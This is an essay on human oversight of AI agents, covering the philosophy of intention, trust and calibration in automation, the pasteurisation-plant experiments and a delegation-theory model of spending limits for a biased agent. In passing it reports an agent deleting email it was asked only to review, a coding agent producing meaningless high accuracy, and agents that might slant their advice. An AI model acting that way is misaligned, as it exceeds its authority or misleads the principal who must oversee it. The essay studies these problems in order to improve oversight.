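# Trust and delegation in human oversight of autonomous agents

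## Acting yourself and handing the action to an agent

Human oversight of AI agents is the practice of watching, approving and correcting software that acts on someone's behalf. An AI agent pursues a goal by using tools, for example to run code, send mail or move files. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, describe agents as systems capable of increasingly complex goal-directed action across several domains, with limited external control. The principal is the person the agent acts for, and the overseer is the person who watches, approves or corrects it. With personal software, one person usually has both roles. Delegation means giving the agent the authority to carry out a task, with some discretion over how. Without this discretion, the agent would need an instruction for each step and would save its principal little work. But the discretion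 also means that the principal knows less about what happens in her name than if she did the work herself.

An office manager has forty old emails to clear from her inbox. She deletes some expired newsletters and archives a finished thread with a supplier. She hesitates over an invoice from March and leaves it where it is because she cannot remember whether accounts paid it. Halfway through, she realises that two messages she has just deleted belong to a dispute the firm may have to document, so she stops, retrieves them from the trash and continues more carefully. If a colleague interrupted her at any point, she could say what she was doing and why without checking the screen.

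A month later another forty emails have piled up, and she asks an agent to clear them while she is in a meeting. Afterwards she has her own request, whatever she saw on the screen before she left, and a short report that the job is complete. Suppose an invoice is missing. The agent may have misread its date, applied a rule that anything older than thirty days should go, or deleted a whole folder without opening the messages in it. Her request and the report fit all of these explanations. She also had no chance to change her mind about the disputed messages, because she didn't read them as she had the first time.

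### Knowing what one is doing

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe gave the best-known account of what the office manager knows about her own action when she clears the mail herself. In *Intention* (1957), she argued that a person can say what she is intentionally doing without having to look. On this account, an action is intentional if a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies to it, and someone who answers "I did not know I was doing that" denies that the question applies. The same action can fall under several descriptions, and a person may know it under one but not another. The office manager may know that she is deleting a message but not that she is deleting the firm's only copy of a contract.

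Anscombe illustrated the point with a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. Thompson (1998), in *Intention*, explains that if the shopper's list doesn't match the basket, he changes what is in the basket, whereas the detective corrects a mismatch by changing his list. An intention works like the shopper's list. When the office manager means to archive a message but accidentally deletes it, the mistake is in what she did. The overseer of an agent is closer to the detective, since she has to build a record of what someone else does, and the record is wrong if it doesn't match those actions. But unlike the detective, she wrote the shopping list herself, as a request, and the agent often compiles the record she receives.

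In another of Anscombe's examples, which is closer still to delegation, a director puts up a building purely by giving orders; he cannot see the site and gets no reports from it. Anscombe called his knowledge of the building "practical knowledge". In *Practical Knowledge of What Happens*, Özaltun (2016) considers the obvious objection that the director knows only what the building is like *if* the workers have obeyed him. Özaltun replies that when they do obey, the building is as it is because he ordered it so, which puts him in a different position from someone whose guess happens to come true. When they disobey, he has no knowledge of the building, but the fault is in performance rather than judgement.

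This is less encouraging for anyone who delegates than it may look, because the director has to settle every question about what to do next, in the right order. Anscombe granted that this would take a superhuman imagination. On Özaltun's reading, the director counts as the builder, rather than the workmen, precisely because he settles those questions. The office manager settled almost nothing. She did not say what counted as old, what to do about invoices, or whether "clear" meant archive or delete, and the agent's software fixed those points during the run. Even if everything went as she would have wished, she has to find out what happened in her inbox, as any bystander would.

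The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) sets out the main objections to Anscombe's claim. Donald Davidson imagined a man who is trying to make ten carbon copies as he writes. He may be making them intentionally without knowing that he is. Defenders answer that he does know he is making the copies, in the sense in which a person can be crossing a road and never reach the other side. Paul Grice objected that beliefs about one's own actions formed without prior evidence would be "licensed wishful thinking", and held that people infer what they are doing from the state of their will and what they know of their abilities. *Understanding “Practical Knowledge”* is more sympathetic. It keeps the idea of a distinctive practical knowledge but denies that people always have it without observation, arguing that Anscombe's stronger claim fits an infinite agent such as God better than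 it fits human beings.

The contrast with delegation holds whichever side of this argument is right. Even on Grice's view, the office manager who infers that she is deleting newsletters starts from her own intention and from years of experience with her own hands. To infer that an agent is deleting newsletters, she must start from a sentence she typed and add premises about how the agent interprets such sentences.

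### Five questions for an overseer

The epistemic gap is the difference between what a person knows about her own action and what an overseer knows about an agent's action. Dividing it into five questions is useful because evidence that settles one can leave the others open.

| Question | When she clears the mail herself | When an agent clears it |
|---|---|---|
| What was the agent aiming at? | She set the aim and can state it | She infers it from her request and from the pattern of deletions |
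| Why did it act so? | She can give a reason for most messages | She has an explanation only if the agent supplies one |
| What did it do? | She sees each message go | She has the report, perhaps a log, and the mailbox as she finds it |
| Was that allowed? | She decides as each case comes up, within her employer's rules | The answer depends on what her request permitted |
| Could she have stopped it? | She can stop between any two messages | Only if she is watching, has time to react and has a control that works |

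The office manager could use a complete log to see what happened to every email, but she would still have to guess why the agent deleted the invoice. A stop button would be of little use to her while she was in a meeting. Whether she permitted the deletion depends on the agent's authorization scope, which is the set of actions the principal has explicitly or implicitly allowed. A principal who never thought about invoices may not know whether she allowed the agent to delete them. Clear instructions help but are not always enough, since at least one agent has deleted email that its user had asked it only to review.

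Words such as "aim" and "reason" also need some care when the agent is software. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not require an AI agent to have mental states like a person's. They point out that a robot might navigate a room and carry out complex tasks there without having beliefs about the room that resemble a human's. So an overseer who asks what the agent was aiming at can be asking only which goal best explains the steps it took and would best predict the next ones.

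### Trust, reliance and calibration

An overseer rarely has full answers to these questions when she must decide whether to let the agent proceed, so she often decides on the basis of trust. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 research review by Lee and See, defines trust as a person's expectation that an agent, whether a machine or another human, will help her achieve her goals when the situation is uncertain and she is vulnerable. Trust in this sense is an attitude, whereas reliance is a behaviour, the act of letting the agent do the work.

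Earlier researchers had used "trust" for beliefs, attitudes, intentions and actions alike. Lee and See kept these apart because many other factors can affect whether an attitude leads to an action. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Workload also affects the decision, as does self-confidence, a person's expectation that she would do the task well herself. Behaviour alone is therefore not a reliable measure of trust. An office manager who hands over her inbox may trust the agent, or she may just lack the time to handle it herself.

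Trust is calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Overtrust leads to misuse, as when the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Distrust leads to disuse, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See distinguish calibration from resolution, which is how precisely a person's trust varies with the system's capability. They also distinguish it from specificity, which is how far a person's trust is tied to particular functions and moments instead of to the whole system. Specificity is especially relevant to agents that do many kinds of work. An email agent might sort newsletters almost perfectly but handle invoices badly, so a single level of trust in it would be wrong for one task or the other.

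Lee and See say trust should rest on performance (what the automation does and has done), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). For the email agent, these would be its record on earlier batches, how it determines that a message is old, and the use its developers intended. Trust based on only one of these can be fragile. An overseer who has seen ten good runs but knows nothing about how the agent picks messages has little reason to expect the eleventh to go well if it involves a new kind of mail.

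Some philosophers would not call any of this trust. Annette Baier argued in 1986 that people can betray our trust, whereas mere reliance can only end in disappointment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* gives the example of an alarm clock, which does not betray its owner when it breaks. For Baier, we trust people when we count on them to act out of goodwill towards us. Critics reply that we trust strangers without presuming any goodwill, and that a confidence trickster relies on his victim's goodwill without trusting the victim. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, concludes that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it, because it has no emotive states and cannot bear responsibility for its actions. He also warns that talk of trustworthy AI diverts responsibility from those who develop and use it. Karen Jones's 1996 account, as summarised in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's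 *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, excludes machinery but allows trust in agents "natural or artificial", and counts firms and government bodies as having wills in a broad sense. Viehoff (2023) observes that people ordinarily speak of trusting or distrusting a map service or a phone battery. Much of this disagreement is about the word "trust", and Lee and See's definition does not require goodwill. Philosophers also argue that, past some threshold, the more a person monitors and constrains another, the less she trusts them, which applies to oversight under either usage. For example, an overseer who checks every deletion in advance relies on the agent for labour but trusts it with very little.

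### Mistakes about one's own actions

A good deal of evidence suggests that people's accounts of themselves are sometimes wrong. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* reviewed experiments in which people misreported the causes of their own behaviour. In one study, shoppers picked the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, yet shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it, nearly all denied that it could have affected them.

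Petter Johansson and colleagues (2005) showed participants pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. Many who missed a swap cited features of the face now in front of them, including features that the face they had preferred lacked. The researchers called this effect choice blindness.

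How much this damages Anscombe's picture is debatable. The stocking shoppers knew that they were choosing stockings but were unaware of a cause of their choice, and Anscombe distinguished causes from reasons. Choice blindness is a more serious challenge, because people sincerely gave reasons for something they had not done. But they gave those reasons afterwards, after being given false evidence, and Anscombe's central claim concerns an action in progress. The office manager's knowledge that she is now clearing her inbox is largely unaffected, but her explanation, an hour later, of why she kept one message and deleted another deserves less trust than she is likely to give it.

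People also misjudge how well their work is going. The research organisation METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who supplied 246 tasks from their own to-do lists. METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without access to AI tools. METR (2026) reports a 20% slowdown with AI, based on data from February to June 2025. Dubach (2026) gives the slowdown as 19% and adds that the developers believed the tools had made them 20% faster.

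The slowdown finding is out of date. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. Dubach's *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved* reports that returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI and new recruits 4% less, though both confidence intervals include a slowdown. METR considers these data unreliable, chiefly because a growing number of developers declined to take part rather than work without AI. Their absence probably makes the speed-up look smaller than it is. Many developers now also run several agents at once, which complicates any measure based on time per task, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). In a passage quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*, METR says that AI probably speeds developers up more in early 2026 than it did a year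 before, but that the data are very weak evidence of how much.

The misjudgement is of more lasting interest than the slowdown. In a May 2026 survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any subgroup, and METR suspects this is because they had in mind the earlier gap between perceived and actual productivity. The survey asked about value, not speed, so it cannot show that the other respondents were wrong, but METR gives tentative reasons to doubt that the increase was as large as they estimated.

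Trust in oneself and trust in an agent therefore rest on different evidence, and both can be badly calibrated. The office manager's confidence in her own clearing-up draws on what she intended and what she remembers, while her confidence in the agent draws on records, past runs and whatever she knows of its design. A complete log may well be a better guide to which messages were cleared than her memory of a tedious half-hour. But she can explain the purpose of her own clearing-up much better than she can explain the purpose of the agent's.

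### Human employees and AI agents

An employer who asks a human assistant to clear her inbox faces a gap too. She cannot read his intentions, and economists built principal-agent theory around this asymmetry of information. But she has several ways to narrow the gap, which *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener et al., 2026) describes by drawing on management theory. A subordinate learns what a superior expects through training and professional socialisation, and picks up unwritten knowledge of how the organisation works. The two can also talk. The employer can ask the assistant whether he sees why the supplier dispute matters, and correct him if his answer shows that he has misunderstood. If she asks why he kept an invoice, she hears from the person who decided to keep it, though his answer is subject to the weaknesses that Nisbett and Wilson found in people's explanations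 of their own decisions.

Training also helps people trust strangers. Lee and See give the example of engineers, whom others trust because of the education and regulation behind the role rather than knowledge of the individual. A developer's reputation and published tests might similarly give people some reason to trust an AI agent, but they concern the product in general and are little evidence of how it will handle one firm's inbox.

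Baum and colleagues hold that none of the ordinary channels is reliably available with an AI agent. It has not gone through professional socialisation, it inherits no tacit knowledge of the organisation, and talking to it is not guaranteed to change its underlying dispositions. The point about tacit knowledge is perhaps too strong. An agent with access to the office manager's old mail could learn a good deal about how she treats invoices, and language models learn from a great deal of writing about office life. The point about conversation is harder to answer. An AI agent will probably reply sensibly if asked whether it understands why the dispute matters. Such a reply from a long-standing colleague is good evidence about what he will do tomorrow, but with an agent the principal needs separate evidence that its later behaviour will match its reply.

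Another difference is that incentives such as a bonus or the threat of dismissal do not correct an autonomous agent's misalignment or behavioural drift. Principal-agent theory assumes an agent with its own interests, which a contract can align with the principal's through rewards and penalties. Baum and colleagues replace divergent interests with misalignment and drift, meaning dispositions the system has inherited or developed that depart from what the principal set out.

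Liability is the channel whose equivalent for AI agents is least settled. A human assistant who destroys records may lose his job or face a claim, and he knows this while he works. The law of agency also gives him duties, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel think several of its principles are relevant to AI: disclosure of information, scope of authority, loyalty, and rules about passing work on to sub-agents. But they list how to assign liability for an AI agent's actions among the questions that governance still has to address. If Ryan is right that AI cannot bear responsibility, liability has to fall on people, whether the principal, the developer or the firm that deployed the system.

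Some evidence suggests that people treat delegating to a machine differently from delegating to a person. Lee and See describe an experiment by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000) in which participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could delegate control of a pump. Some believed they were delegating to another operator and others to an automatic controller, but all were delegating to the same controller. Trust predicted delegation to the automation more strongly than delegation to the supposed human. Participants who thought others saw them as untrustworthy were more willing to delegate to the supposed human, but this effect did not appear with the machine. One possible explanation the researchers offered is that operators feel they share responsibility with a human partner but are ultimately responsible themselves when they delegate to a machine.

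## Choosing between oneself and the machine in a simulated plant

By the time of that pump experiment, psychologists had been using simulated pasteurisation plants for years to study when people take over from a machine. John Lee and his supervisor at the University of Illinois, Neville Moray, published a series of experiments in 1992 and 1994, and Bonnie Muir and Moray published two more in 1996. Lee and Moray found that operators tended to use the automatic controls when their trust in them exceeded their confidence in their own manual control, and that they were slow to switch between automatic and manual control.

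### The plant and its faults

The operator has to produce as much pasteurised juice as possible. Juice burns if it gets too hot and has to be recirculated if it stays too cool. Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, describe a later version of the plant with a raw juice pump, a steam pump and a heater to control. The operator can switch between manual and automatic control at any time. Because the simulation includes realistic heat transfer, time lags and feedback loops, the effects of a wrong setting may take a while to appear.

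Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, reports four experiments with a simulated plant. Operators rated their trust in the automatic controllers and their self-confidence in manual control, and Lee compared these ratings with how they divided the work between the two. He also introduced transient and continuous faults. In the first experiment, a fault affected trust for several trials. In the second, a statistical model based on trust, self-confidence and individual bias explained 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in operators' use of three automatic controllers. The third experiment gave similar results with different faults. In the fourth, operators checked a controller more often when they distrusted it.

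Those percentages reflect more than trust and self-confidence. Gao and Lee explain that the model also included each operator's individual bias and how much the operator had used the automation before. Someone who used it in the last trial may well use it in the next one out of habit.

Muir and Moray (1996) found in *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* that operators' trust ratings depended mainly on how competent they thought the automation was. Any sign of incompetence reduced trust significantly, even if it had no effect on the plant's overall performance.

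Muir and Moray's account of how trust develops has held up less well. They reported that trust rested first on faith, then on dependability and finally on predictability. Lee, Yamani and colleagues repeated the procedure with undergraduates in *Revisiting human-machine trust* (2021) and found that dependability best predicted trust. Jieun Lee reached the same conclusion in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020), from experiments that included a replication with 12 students. She also confirmed that trust lost through a fault can recover once the machine runs without errors.

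### Trust minus self-confidence

Gao and Lee state the rule as a difference:

preference for automation = trust − self-confidence

An operator leans towards the automatic controls if her trust in them exceeds her confidence in her own manual control, and towards manual control if it falls short. She may therefore use a machine she distrusts because she has even less confidence in herself, or leave off one she trusts highly because she thinks she can do better.

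The rule also means that calibrated trust isn't enough for a good decision. Suppose the office manager's agent handles 80 of every 100 emails correctly, and she knows this. Suppose too that she cares only about the number of mistakes, though a fuller account of when to delegate would have to include her time and the seriousness of each error.

| Her view of herself | Emails she would really get right | Emails she thinks she would get right | Trust minus self-confidence | Her choice | Avoidable mistakes per 100 |
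|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 90 | 90 | 80 − 90 = −10 | Does it herself | 0 |
| Too low | 90 | 70 | 80 − 70 = +10 | Delegates | 10 |
| Too high | 60 | 90 | 80 − 90 = −10 | Does it herself | 20 |

Her trust in the agent is exactly right in all three rows. Better information about the agent would not help her in the second or third, because there she misjudges herself. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* classifies a misjudgement of either the manual or the automatic option as an appraisal error, as distinct from an action error, in which the operator knowingly picks the option with the worse expected result.

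Misplaced self-confidence can be hard to correct because people often learn about an option only by using it. In Gao and Lee's model, the operator's belief about an option moves towards the truth when information about that option is available and drifts back to its starting point otherwise. An office manager gets no new evidence of how well she would sort the mail if she always delegates it, or of how well the agent would if she never does.

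### Why operators are slow to switch

Operators in the plant did not switch between manual and automatic control every time their trust in the automation rose above or fell below their self-confidence. Gao and Lee represent this with a threshold. An operator using the automation keeps using it until her self-confidence exceeds her trust by a certain margin, and returns to it only when her trust exceeds her self-confidence by the same margin. Trust also changes gradually, since each new level depends partly on the previous one.

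A second example with the email agent shows how these two kinds of inertia combine. The office manager is delegating, her trust is 80, and her self-confidence stays at 70. Her margin for switching is 15. Then a fault cuts the agent's success rate to 40, and after each batch her trust moves halfway towards that figure. After the first batch her trust falls to 60 and the difference is −10, so she keeps delegating. After the second it falls to 50 and the difference is −20, so she takes over.

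Now suppose she can see the agent's results even while she does the work herself, and the developer fixes the fault. Her trust climbs to 65, then 72.5, and eventually back to nearly 80. But it never exceeds her self-confidence by more than 10, which is less than her margin, so she keeps sorting her own mail. Her trust and self-confidence are then about the same as when she was delegating, and the two situations differ only because of the fault in between. Gao and Lee's full model adds random variation, which might sometimes lead her to delegate again.

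Gao and Lee tested the model on a later experiment in which 24 people ran the plant in four-minute trials, with faults that affected either the automatic or the manual controls and grew in size. The model accounted for 74% to 79% of the variance in the four conditions. The threshold was essential. Participants usually spent a whole trial in one mode, and without the threshold the model accounted for only 6% of the variance in one condition. However, Gao and Lee chose the parameter values partly by searching for a good fit to the same data, so the test shows that the model can reproduce this behaviour, but not that it would predict behaviour in a new plant.

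Operators' reluctance to switch between manual and automatic control can be stronger in one direction. *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process* (Lee and Moray, 1992) reports that operators switched to manual control when faults disabled the automation. But when disturbances affected manual control, very few switched to automatic, and the others persisted even when this led to a catastrophic failure. Engaging the automation took no more keystrokes than a manual command, so effort does not explain the difference. Lee and Moray concluded that operators were biased towards persisting with manual control.

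This is not evidence of a general preference for manual control. Gao and Lee's data suggested a bias towards the automatic controls, and participants in the 2021 replication used automatic control more than Muir and Moray's participants had. The preference may depend on the participants, the interface or how used the participants are to automation in general.

The more recent *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (Nargund, Caetano and colleagues, 2025) had 21 chess players share each turn with an AI. One partner picked the type of piece and the other picked the move, and the human could swap roles before every turn. Here too, players generally kept their current role over more than 1,100 decisions. This is weaker evidence of inertia than it looks, since a player who preferred one role would behave the same way.

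### Tests with AI

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) also found both halves of the rule in an experiment with 240 American adults and a simulated AI assistant, reported in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*. Participants did ten trials each of checking grammar, planning travel and answering questions about images. On each trial they could answer themselves or let the AI answer, and then they saw the correct answer. The researchers fixed the AI's accuracy at 30% for grammar, 60% for travel and 90% for images. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be right next time and how confident they were in their own ability.

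In a model that included both ratings, belief in the AI's accuracy had a coefficient of 1.92 and self-confidence a coefficient of −1.54. Ten more points of belief went with about 21% higher odds of delegating, and ten more points of self-confidence with about 14% lower odds. If people acted only on the difference between the two ratings, the coefficients would be equal in size and opposite in sign. The estimate for belief is somewhat larger, and Biswas and colleagues call it the stronger influence, but with standard errors of 0.32 and 0.34 the results are also compatible with equal weights.

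The same experiment suggests how people can misjudge an AI when comparing it with themselves. After each trial, participants revised their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, prescribes. They also carried beliefs from one task to the next. Ten more points of belief in the AI at the end of one task went with about three more at the start of the next, although the AI's accuracy differed greatly between the tasks. An office manager whose agent has done well with newsletters may therefore trust it too much with invoices. She would also find it harder to correct herself than these participants did, because nobody shows her the right answer after each email.

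Participants in this experiment had only two options, but people often want a third. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026) asked 56 people, mostly computer science and engineering students, to watch seven short videos each and inspect answers presented as coming from an AI. After each video, participants rated their trust from 0 to 4 and said whether they would reject the AI's help, use it but check the output, or delegate fully on a similar task in future. Across 392 trials, they chose to check the output in 58.7%, reject the help in 29.1% and delegate fully in 12.2%.

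When a participant's trust was one point above her own average, her odds of choosing a stronger form of delegation were about 15 times as high. Yet in 79.3% of the trials with a trust rating of 3 or 4, participants kept control by verifying or rejecting. Even at the highest rating, they delegated fully in only 27 of 64 trials. They delegated fully three times with a rating of 2 or less.

This fits badly with a rule that has only two outcomes, although it doesn't refute the rule. Checking takes some effort but protects against errors that a trusted system may still make, so a person could reasonably trust an AI and still check it. Chiatti and colleagues did not measure self-confidence in a way that would show how much of the checking it explains. Their middle option also covers very different amounts of work, from glancing at one part of a video to answering the whole question again.

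### Keeping a task one would trust an agent to do

A person may also want to keep a task for reasons unrelated to who would do it better. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI. Each considered nine tasks, all from different areas of life, and said how much of each task an AI should do if it could do all of it. They wanted it to do everything in only 15% of cases. They were most keen to hand over travel and communication tasks and least keen to hand over mental health and emotional support, where they wanted no automation in 31.8% of cases.

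Trust again strongly predicted how much automation people wanted. On five-point scales, each additional point of trust was associated with about 0.47 of a point more desired automation. But at the same level of trust, people who worried that automation would make their lives less exciting or fulfilling wanted less of it. This effect was much smaller, at about 0.08 of a point, but it cannot come from doubts about the AI's competence if the statistical adjustment for trust was adequate. Someone who enjoys choosing recipes may think an agent would choose good ones and still prefer to do it herself, because doing the task may be part of what she wants. In the plant, however, only the amount of juice counts, so an operator who knowingly picked the less productive option would be making an action error.

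Wheeler and colleagues also asked respondents who wanted some automation how the AI should work. Many described an AI that does the task while the person stays involved, which the researchers call bounded autonomy. One person wanted an agent to find appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Only 8.8% of usable answers explicitly reserved review, approval or a final decision for the human, while 66.2% asked for some form of help or collaboration. The survey is better evidence that people want to stay involved than that they want to approve each consequential step, although respondents may have taken such approval for granted.

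Another reason to stay involved at work is that people need to understand the result. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals at a technology company use a coding agent on a data-science assignment for 30 minutes. The professionals had to build a model that predicts which employees will leave, using data that did not record who had left. Left to itself, the agent tended to invent a measure of leaving from some of the data and then "predict" it from those same data, which produced high but meaningless accuracy.

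Four of the eight experts explored the data, steered the agent by hand and examined its work critically. All four had reported relatively high trust in AI before they started. One understood the work fully but completed only an eighth of the notebook, and said that with more time he would be "building a mental map" to help him find ideas. Other participants mentioned having to answer for the result or to fix it later. Across the whole group, human involvement correlated positively with understanding (0.73) and negatively with completeness of the work (−0.59).

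The reverse also happened when a designer with the lowest trust in the group, who knew little data science, handed substantial decisions to the agent. "I feel uncomfortable asking AI to do it. But I need to," she said. The difference rule accounts for her choice fairly well, because her self-confidence was low too. But she delegated for lack of an alternative, and although she kept reading the agent's output, she said she could not really pick out problems in it.

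### Stated choices and open-ended work

Much of this recent evidence concerns what people say they would do. Respondents to Wheeler and colleagues' survey judged hypothetical tasks, and Chiatti and colleagues' participants chose a policy that had no effect on the next video. People can easily say they would check an AI's answer when they don't have to spend time checking it.

Ma and colleagues asked participants to rate how involved they usually stay when working with an agent, on a scale from 1 to 5, and two researchers rated their involvement in the session on the same scale. The 12 novices rated themselves 1.08 points higher on average than the researchers did, while the experts' ratings were close to the researchers'. Part of the novices' gap may come from the task, since they described their usual work and then faced something unfamiliar. The size of the gap is uncertain because the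 study had only 20 participants, all from one company. It is still worrying for oversight, because the people least able to spot the agent's mistakes also overstated how closely they would supervise it.

The plant experiments measured real choices with consequences inside the simulation, which makes them stronger on this point. Their weakness is that delegating to an automatic controller is much simpler than delegating to an autonomous agent, because the controller has a known purpose and a fixed set of variables to adjust. The operator doesn't have to wonder whether it misread her request or was allowed to turn on the heater. Of the five things an overseer needs to know, she is mostly concerned with two: what the controller is doing and whether she can stop it. The plant gives her displays for the first and a manual mode for the second.

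Both terms in the subtraction, trust and self-confidence, are harder to estimate when the machine is an AI agent with discretion. The office manager should trust the agent more with some kinds of email than with others, and she may not know in advance which kinds it will encounter. Her self-confidence may also concern a different job from the agent's, since she might clear forty messages by reading them while the agent writes a rule and applies it to the whole mailbox. Taking back control is also less useful than in the plant, where an operator who switches to manual can often bring the temperature back into range. If the manager stops the agent after it has sent a message to a supplier, she cannot unsend it.

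## A formal model of when to let an agent choose

Comparing trust with self-confidence works well when the only risk is that a machine may do the job badly. An AI agent may do the job well and still pursue a goal slightly different from its principal's. It may also have information that she lacks, which is often why she wants its help. Economists call this combination the principal-agent problem. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) treats AI value alignment as an instance of it. When developers specify a system's objective poorly or incompletely, the system pursues something other than what they wanted, much as an employee may not act in an employer's best interests.

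Much of principal-agent theory is about pay, which is little help with an agent that a bonus cannot motivate. Delegation theory is a branch that does not rely on pay. In *Optimal delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2008) analyse a principal who cannot make payments depend on what the agent does. Instead, she commits to a set of permitted decisions, and the better-informed agent picks the one it prefers. She must decide how large to make the set.

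### An agent that overspends

Suppose the office manager wants an agent to restock the supply cupboard. The right amount to spend is between $0 and $1,000, and as far as she knows, every amount in that range is equally likely. The agent can work out the right amount exactly by checking the stock and the prices. But its developers trained it to avoid shortages, so if left to choose, it would always overspend by a fixed sum, b.

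The right amount to spend is s and the amount spent is a, with all amounts in thousands of dollars. Her loss is the squared error, (a − s)², so overspending by $200 is four times as bad as overspending by $100.

If she decides alone, her best choice is the middle of the range, $500. Her average loss is the variance of a number spread evenly between 0 and 1, which is 1/12, or about 0.083. If she lets the agent decide, it spends s + b and her loss is always b². Delegation is therefore better when b² is less than 1/12, which means an overspend of less than about $289. For example, the loss from delegating is 0.040 at b = 0.2, which is better than deciding alone, but 0.123 at b = 0.35, which is worse.

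She could also delegate with a spending limit. The best limit equals the average right amount across the cases in which it binds, meaning it stops the agent from spending more, because in those cases the agent spends exactly the limit. A limit of 1 − b meets this condition. At b = 0.2 the limit is $800, which binds whenever the right amount is above $600, and right amounts between $600 and $1,000 average $800.

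The loss under this limit has two parts. The agent overspends freely when s is below 1 − 2b, which contributes b²(1 − 2b). Above that point it spends 1 − b, and the right amount is at most b away on either side, which contributes ⅔b³. Together:

average loss with the limit = b² − 4/3 b³

At b = 0.2, her loss with a limit is 0.029 instead of 0.040. At b = 0.35, with a limit of $650, it is 0.065, which is less than the 0.083 she would lose by deciding alone, so she should delegate to this agent, but only with a limit.

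*Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) credits Bengt Holmström with proving in 1977 that the best set of permitted decisions in this setting is an unbroken range. It adds that delegation is worthwhile only if b is at most 0.5. At b = 0.5, the limit has fallen to $500 and the agent always spends exactly that, so the principal might as well decide herself. Such limits are common in practice. *Random Cap* (Jia, 2026) lists spending limits, price caps, deficit ceilings and the maximum tariffs that governments accept in trade agreements.

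### Asking for advice instead

The manager might prefer to ask the agent how much to spend and then decide for herself. This works perfectly if the agent reports honestly, but an agent that wants her to overspend has a reason to exaggerate. If she subtracts $200 from its figure to compensate, it can add another $200.

At b = 0.2, the agent can credibly report only whether the right amount is above or below $100. She then spends $550 if it is above and $50 if it is below, the averages of the two ranges. If the right amount is exactly $100, the agent wants her to spend $300, which is equally far from both, so it gains nothing by misreporting. Her average loss is 0.061, which is lower than if she decided alone but higher than if she delegated. Once b reaches 0.25, she can't rely on anything the agent tells her.

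| Overspend (b) | She decides alone | She asks for advice | She delegates freely | She delegates with a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.20 | 0.083 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.35 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.123 | 0.065 |
| 0.50 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

The numbers are consistent with a more general result. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) shows that a principal does better to delegate to an informed agent than to communicate with it, as long as their conflict of interest is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. It also finds that keeping a right of veto typically makes the principal worse off unless the conflict is extreme. This suggests that requiring human approval, though meant as a safeguard, can have a downside. But the result concerns an agent that shapes what it reveals to get its way. An AI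 agent might overspend when acting and still give an accurate figure when asked, in which case advice would be the best option in every row of the table.

### What the principal may not know

The manager in this example knows how likely each amount is and exactly how much the agent overspends, and she can be sure that it has checked the cupboard. A real principal may not know any of this.

Suppose first that she is unsure of the overspend, b, and thinks it is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.35. The same method as before gives a best single limit of about $715 and an average loss of 0.049. If she knew b each time and could adjust the limit, her average loss would be 0.047, so not knowing b adds only about 0.002. *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias* shows more generally that if large errors matter sufficiently more than small ones, the principal should give every agent the same limit, whatever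 the mix of preferences among them.

Mistakes about the probabilities can matter more. In an example from Jia, restated in the terms used here, the right amount is either $400 or $900, and the agent wants to spend $100 too much. If the principal permits only those two amounts, the agent always picks the right one, because $400 is the nearest it can get to $500. Under the best upper limit, $900, it spends $500 when it should spend $400. A short list of permitted actions can therefore work better than an upper limit.

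He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Delegation without Priors*, consider a principal who has no idea how likely each amount is and judges a rule by its worst case. For b up to 0.5, no fixed rule guarantees her a loss below b², and she can guarantee b² by letting the agent choose any amount from $0 to $1,000. The spending limit no longer helps, because in the worst case the right amount may be so low that the limit never binds. She can do somewhat better by drawing the limits at random. Every draw permits the same low default amount and forbids a range just above it, and some draws also permit a range of higher amounts. At b = 0.35 this lowers the worst-case loss from 0.123 to 0.104, but at b = 0.2 it makes almost no difference. The guarantee holds even if she knows only the most that the agent might overspend.

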